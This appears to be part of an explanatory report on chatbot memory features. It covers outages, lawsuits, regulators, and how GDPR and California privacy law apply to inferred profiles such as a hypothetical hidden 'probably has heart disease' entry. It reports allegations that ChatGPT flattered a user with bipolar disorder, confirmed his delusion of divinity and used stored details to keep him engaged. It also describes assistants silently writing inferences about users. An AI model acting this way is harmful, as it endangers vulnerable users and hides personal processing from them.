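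OpenAI recorded the best-documented loss of memories on its own status page. It investigated the missing memories, restored some, warned that people who had created new ones during the fault might see gaps, and then reported a full recovery. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025) dates the start to 6 November and lists the incident as "Minor". OpenAI's record does not include the cause or the number of people affected.

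Backing up memories was easier when they were a list. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* advised paying subscribers to copy the whole memory page into a document. In 2024, people without a copy could recover their entries by searching a data export for the confirmation message that Dash and colleagues later used. Someone who loses an improved-memory profile has much less to rebuild it from, since the summary is incomplete and exports no longer seem to include memory entries.

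### Reactions to the 2026 changes

Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* includes a January 2026 post from a user who called ChatGPT's new ability to find old conversations "great" and enjoyed asking what they had been talking about a year earlier.

People disagreed more about the rewritten profile in June. *ChatGPT这个“做梦”功能，我希望所有AI都来抄* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, says in its headline that every AI should copy the dreaming feature. It argues that people rarely introduce important information with "please remember", and instead mention their equipment while asking for advice, or their taste in hotels while planning a trip. The article appeared two days after the launch, when OpenAI was offering the feature only to American subscribers, so its praise is based more on the idea than on long use.

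Amanda Caswell's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Tom's Guide, 2026) found the profile harder to audit than the old list. Caswell kept the feature on anyway and thought most people should, since it saves users from repeating themselves. She advised opening the summary every so often to check whether it's right. This is sensible, but she worries most about a wrong assumption that shapes every answer without the user noticing, and the summary may not show it.

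By October, Werdmuller (2026) had predicted in *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* that ChatGPT would not be "a good steward of that power". He quoted a Futurism article on the study by Dash and colleagues. The article stressed that ChatGPT had created 96 percent of memories "unilaterally" and that users had "little overt control" over them. The figure summarizes the study fairly, but it describes saved memories, not the profiles that ChatGPT was writing by the time Werdmuller's post appeared.

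## Privacy complaints and what data protection law requires

Little of this criticism has reached a regulator or a court. No data protection authority in the EU or the UK seems to have decided whether an assistant may write to memory without telling the user. Nor does any American court or the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits object to ChatGPT's memory, but only as one of the features that allegedly harmed somebody's mental health. The closest case about a default setting concerns Gemini's access to email.

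### Lawsuits that blame memory for a crisis

In June 2026 Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT spent weeks confirming his belief that he was Jesus Christ, and in March 2025 he tried to kill himself. Lines objects that memory was on by default. He alleges that ChatGPT used it to store his medical history, relationships and beliefs, and built a "comprehensive psychiatric profile" that kept him talking.

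The profile may have been less elaborate than this suggests. Lines attempted suicide about two weeks before OpenAI extended memory to all past conversations. According to OpenAI's public account, ChatGPT until then had only the list of saved memories, which Lines could have read and deleted. The complaint quotes many of ChatGPT's replies, but its passages on memory quote no stored entries. But Lines kept using ChatGPT after the upgrade, and he attributes to stored information a 23 April reply that called his pain "proof of your divinity". OpenAI's records, or a data export from the time, could show what ChatGPT had saved and when.

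Lines also faults OpenAI for not using what it had stored. He had told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication, and he argues that these facts, together with his messages about being divine, should have set off a safety response. The two criticisms are compatible, but OpenAI would have to keep less health information to protect his privacy and might have to keep more to recognise a manic episode that builds up over several weeks.

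Lines is suing over defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. None of these claims is based on privacy law, so he could win without the court deciding whether OpenAI was allowed to store his diagnosis. OpenAI doesn't seem to have filed a public answer yet.

Rita Chesterton, a 49-year-old from Pennsylvania, had sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 5 March. She alleges that the April 2025 upgrade let ChatGPT build detailed profiles of users by default (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). She had a psychotic break that July, so the timing fits the new memory better than in Lines's case. Her claims are also for negligence, failure to warn and unfair competition, and she wants compensation, a refund of her subscription and an order for stronger protections. Microsoft declined to comment and OpenAI didn't respond to Redmond, although it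 has disputed allegations in similar cases and says it keeps improving its safeguards.

By April 2026, people had filed roughly a dozen such suits against OpenAI. Most focus on GPT-4o's flattery and hurried release. A jury could find ChatGPT defective for those reasons alone, so courts might not rule on memory even if plaintiffs win several of the suits.

### Gemini in Gmail and the problem of proof

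In 2025 two Google users filed a proposed class action, *Thele v. Google*. They claimed that Google had first asked people to opt in to Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet, then turned it on by default and left users to switch it off. The legal grounds include California's wiretapping law and the state's constitutional right to privacy (Holland & Knight, 2026). According to the National Law Review, Thele said he had received no notice and given no consent. He described the kinds of information Gemini could derive from messages, such as medical details and religious affiliation, but didn't identify particular messages.

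Google denied wrongdoing and argued that the two users hadn't alleged that Gemini accessed any specific communication of theirs. On 7 July 2026 Judge Noel Wise agreed and dismissed the case, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). She gave the plaintiffs 21 days to file an amended complaint. They filed one, which MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported in August, and the case still seems to be open.

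The case is about reading email, but the judge's reasoning would also make it harder to sue over silent profile updates. Plaintiffs in American federal courts have to show a concrete injury, and the judge noted that these plaintiffs hadn't observed Gemini using their data, for example through targeted ads or personalised suggestions. A user whose assistant quietly writes "worried about heart" into a hidden profile is in the same position, while a user who sees "Saved to memory: has chest pains" can take a screenshot. This gives companies a bad incentive, because the less they show users, the harder they are to sue.

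Being able to turn the feature off also helped Google. The judge found that the plaintiffs could "eliminate any risk of future harm by disabling the feature", according to Wen, whose law firm defends technology companies. This reasoning works only for people who know the feature exists, as these two did once they had sued. Lines and Chesterton filed in a state court, where the federal rule about injury doesn't apply.

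### What regulators have done

On 30 October 2025 a coalition of 36 privacy and consumer advocates asked the FTC to stop Meta from using conversations with its chatbots to choose the ads and posts people see. Meta had announced the plan on 1 October and intended to start on 16 December. The coalition relied on the law against unfair and deceptive practices and on an existing FTC order that restricts how Meta handles personal information (EPIC, *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta’s Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data*, 2025).

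Some of the objections in the coalition's letter would also apply to memory. EPIC and its partners complain that Meta used a single sentence in an email to tell users about using their "interactions with AIs", and that most people don't follow corporate blogs. The Record noted that Meta offered no way to opt in. But the letter is about what Meta does with conversations afterwards, so a company could meet every demand in it and still keep a hidden profile for personalising replies. The FTC doesn't seem to have responded publicly.

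Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the supervision of Google, OpenAI and many other technology companies under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December, describes talks with several companies about agents and "other personalised intelligence tools". Some of the companies had planned to train models on private messages that their tools could reach, but they have now promised not to. Several have also made commitments about special-category data.

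The statement covers only model training. The Commission is still assessing other problems with these tools, which may include memory, but it doesn't mention memory or name any company. It obtained the promises in private talks, so there is no published decision that a user could cite in a later complaint.

The Council of Europe, a 46-member body separate from the EU, addresses memory more directly. Its data protection committee has been drafting guidelines on how an existing privacy treaty, Convention 108+, applies to language models. Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, reports that the August version lists as one risk that memory functions will keep conversation history indefinitely. An earlier version from May, the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), warns that people may be unable to use their rights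 if they have no accessible traces of their data and no effective interface. That warning fits users who are shown an incomplete memory summary. The guidelines interpret the treaty and add no duties to it. The committee planned to adopt them in November 2026.

### Complaints about training data and false answers

The better-known European complaints against OpenAI are not about memory. In August 2023 the Polish security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to his national regulator on grounds of lawful basis, transparency, fairness, access and privacy by design (IAPP, 2023). The Austrian privacy group noyb followed in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argued that a system shouldn't produce data about people if it can't do so accurately (Fortune, 2024). Both complaints predate most of ChatGPT's memory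 features. A class action described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hit With Class Action Lawsuit* accuses OpenAI of passing ChatGPT users' data to Meta and Google, which doesn't concern memory either.

According to Verdict, when noyb's client asked for access to his data, OpenAI gave him only what belonged to his ChatGPT account, not what the model had learned in training. It also said that it couldn't remove the birth date alone and could only block all his personal details. Neither answer would work for memory, because the company stores it with the account and outside the model. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) compares such a store to a conventional database of personal information, with the usual duties of access, correction and deletion.

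### When memory may be on by default in Europe

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases, such as consent, to process personal data. Recital 32, part of the law's explanatory introduction, says that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity don't count as consent. A company that relies on consent for memory therefore has to leave the feature off until the user turns it on.

But consent is only one of the six legal bases. A company can instead rely on its "legitimate interests", if the user's interests and rights don't outweigh them, or argue that it needs memory to perform its contract with the user. So memory that is on by default is not unlawful for that reason alone; its lawfulness depends on which basis the company has chosen and whether that basis is valid for the data in question. Google relies on consent and legitimate interests for different parts of Gemini's memory.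 OpenAI launched chat-history memory switched off in Europe, which would be consistent with relying on consent.

Whatever the legal basis, Article 25 requires a company's product to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This limits how much data the company collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can access them. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the national regulators, says in its Guidelines 4/2019 that the company must choose default settings that allow only strictly necessary processing, and must be able to justify them.

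Much then depends on how the company describes its purpose. Suggesting tonight's dinner doesn't require a permanent health record. But if the purpose is "personalising all future conversations", almost any fact might be necessary, and Article 25 would hardly restrict anything. The law does require purposes to be specific, so a regulator could reject one that broad. A company could fairly easily defend saving the diet by default, but saving "has chest pains" with no end date would be hard to justify. That entry would be easier to defend if it expired after a week or two.

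Article 13 of the GDPR requires companies to tell people, when collecting their data, what the data is for, the legal basis, how long the company will keep it and what rights people have. A privacy notice can cover all this at the start, so the GDPR doesn't explicitly require a notice at every memory write. Someone who wants one has to argue from the general duties of fairness and transparency. A regulator might accept that argument for a surprising inference, but probably not for an entry such as "is vegetarian".

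The rules are much stricter for special-category data, which appear in about 7 percent of ChatGPT's saved memories by Dash and colleagues' count. Article 9 forbids processing such data unless one of its exceptions applies, and those exceptions don't include legitimate interests or contracts. For a chat assistant, the obvious exception is explicit consent, which requires the user to agree in clear terms to this particular use, so a setting that is on by default isn't enough.

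Claude's opt-in for sensitive topics comes closest to explicit consent under Article 9 of the GDPR, but consent must be specific, and a single switch for all sensitive topics may be too broad. Read strictly, Article 9 applies even when an assistant answers a question about chest pains and saves nothing. Regulators have not settled what a company must ask users before an ordinary chat about health, let alone before the assistant remembers it.

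### An inferred heart condition

Suppose the vegetarian who mentioned chest pains lives in Lyon and had only strained a muscle. Background synthesis combined the mention of chest pains with a question about cholesterol and wrote "probably has heart disease" in the profile. The assistant didn't tell the user, and the line doesn't appear in the memory summary. The user becomes suspicious when every exercise plan is oddly gentle.

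The company might first argue that its own guess isn't the user's personal data. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017, in a case about an examiner's comments on an exam script, that opinions and assessments can qualify. The company could cite a 2014 judgment in which the court found that a legal analysis in an immigration file wasn't itself personal data, even though the facts in it were. But the company would very probably lose, because a line about this user's heart is much more like the examiner's comments.

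It would also struggle to deny that the line is health data. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information counts as special-category data even if it reveals something sensitive only indirectly, and in 2023 that it doesn't matter whether the information is correct. In 2024 it treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data even though the customer might have been buying for somebody else. "Probably has heart disease" is therefore almost certainly covered, despite being a guess and wrong. It's less clear how vague a line can be before the rule stops applying. "Prefers gentle exercise" may come from the same inference, but it doesn't mention a disease.

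Without explicit consent, the company had no good legal ground for storing the line. The user volunteered the information about chest pains, but asking for help with dinner isn't agreeing to a permanent record of heart disease. The company's best answer is probably that it tries to keep health conditions out of memory and failed to in this case. That wouldn't make the storage lawful, though a regulator would take it into account when deciding on a fine.

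| What the user can demand | What the company could answer | How good the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the line (Article 15) | "Everything is in your summary and your export" | Bad, if both leave the line out |
| | "How we infer things is a trade secret" | This may protect the method, but not the line itself |
| A correction to "had a strained muscle" (Article 16) | "The line accurately records what our system guessed" | Weak, because the line is there to tailor advice, and for that purpose it is false |
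| Erasure (Article 17) | "We have deleted the line" | Incomplete, if the next revision can infer it again from old chats |
| An end to such inferences (Article 21) | "That right applies only to legitimate interests, and we rely on consent" | Right about Article 21, but the user can then withdraw consent |

The company normally has a month to answer a request, with up to two more if it is complicated. The user should ask for a copy of all personal data, explicitly including inferences, rather than rely on the export button. The button may serve a different right, data portability under Article 20, which covers only data that the user provided. A company can therefore leave inferences out of a portability file, but access under Article 15 has no such limit. The European Data Protection Board's guidance on access requests expressly includes inferred data, such as the results of personalisation.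 Researchers could also use access requests, now that ChatGPT's exports no longer seem to contain memory entries. Volunteers could each file a request and compare the reply with their memory summary.

A profile that keeps changing creates another problem, because a revision may have softened or removed "probably has heart disease" by the time the company replies. The GDPR doesn't oblige companies to keep old versions in case somebody asks. The user could then receive an honest and complete answer that doesn't explain the exercise plans. In this respect, it is easier to hold a company to account when it keeps a fixed list of saved memories.

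The law is also unclear about whether the company must stop its system from making the same inference again. The company can easily erase the line from memory, but the chats about chest pains and cholesterol remain in the history, where the user may want to keep them. A lasting instruction not to infer heart disease would be a sensible remedy, but the company would have to store the words "heart disease" as part of that instruction.

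The position is harder still if the assistant never writes the guess down. With chat-history reference, a model could reread the same chats before each reply and infer each time that the user has a bad heart, without storing that inference. The user would have no line to copy, correct or erase, but the company would still be processing personal data. Rijo reports that, under the Council of Europe's draft, a system with no personal data in its input or output may still process some in the steps between. In practice, the user's best option would be to delete the chats or turn the feature off.

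If the company refuses, the user can complain for free to the French regulator, the CNIL, or go to court. Unlike the Gmail users in California, they don't have to show harm to ask for their data or file a complaint. They would have to show actual damage to get compensation, but distress can count. The Irish regulator would usually handle a complaint against a company with its European headquarters in Ireland, and such cases can take years.

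The rules may change in the meantime. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, partly to make it easier for companies to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Ireland chairs the negotiations between member states in the second half of 2026. noyb's *AI* (2026) describes a leaked Irish government paper as putting AI companies' profits ahead of Europeans' fundamental rights, though noyb campaigns against the changes. If the amendments weaken Article 9, the user would lose their best argument in the case of the inferred heart condition.

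### How California differs

California's privacy law is clearer than Europe's about inferences. As Loomba and Leong point out, it expressly treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a business must disclose such inferences on request, even if it generated them itself. A user in California could therefore demand to see "probably has heart disease" without first arguing that the inference counts as personal information. Californians also have a right to correct inaccurate information.

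The right to deletion is less certain, because the statute lets people delete information that a business has collected "from the consumer", and a company could argue that it generated the guess about heart disease rather than collecting it. The user might then be entitled to see and dispute the line, but not to have it deleted. European users don't face this gap, because Article 17 covers personal data from any source.

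California also doesn't generally require a company to ask adults before it processes health information. It lets people limit some uses of sensitive data, but they have to know about this right and exercise it. Memory that is on by default is therefore much easier to defend there than under Article 9.

Individuals generally can't sue under this law, except over certain data breaches. The attorney general and a state privacy agency enforce it. This helps explain why Lines and Chesterton sued over a defective product and Thele over wiretapping. They had to use laws written for other problems, which don't include a right to see what an assistant has stored.
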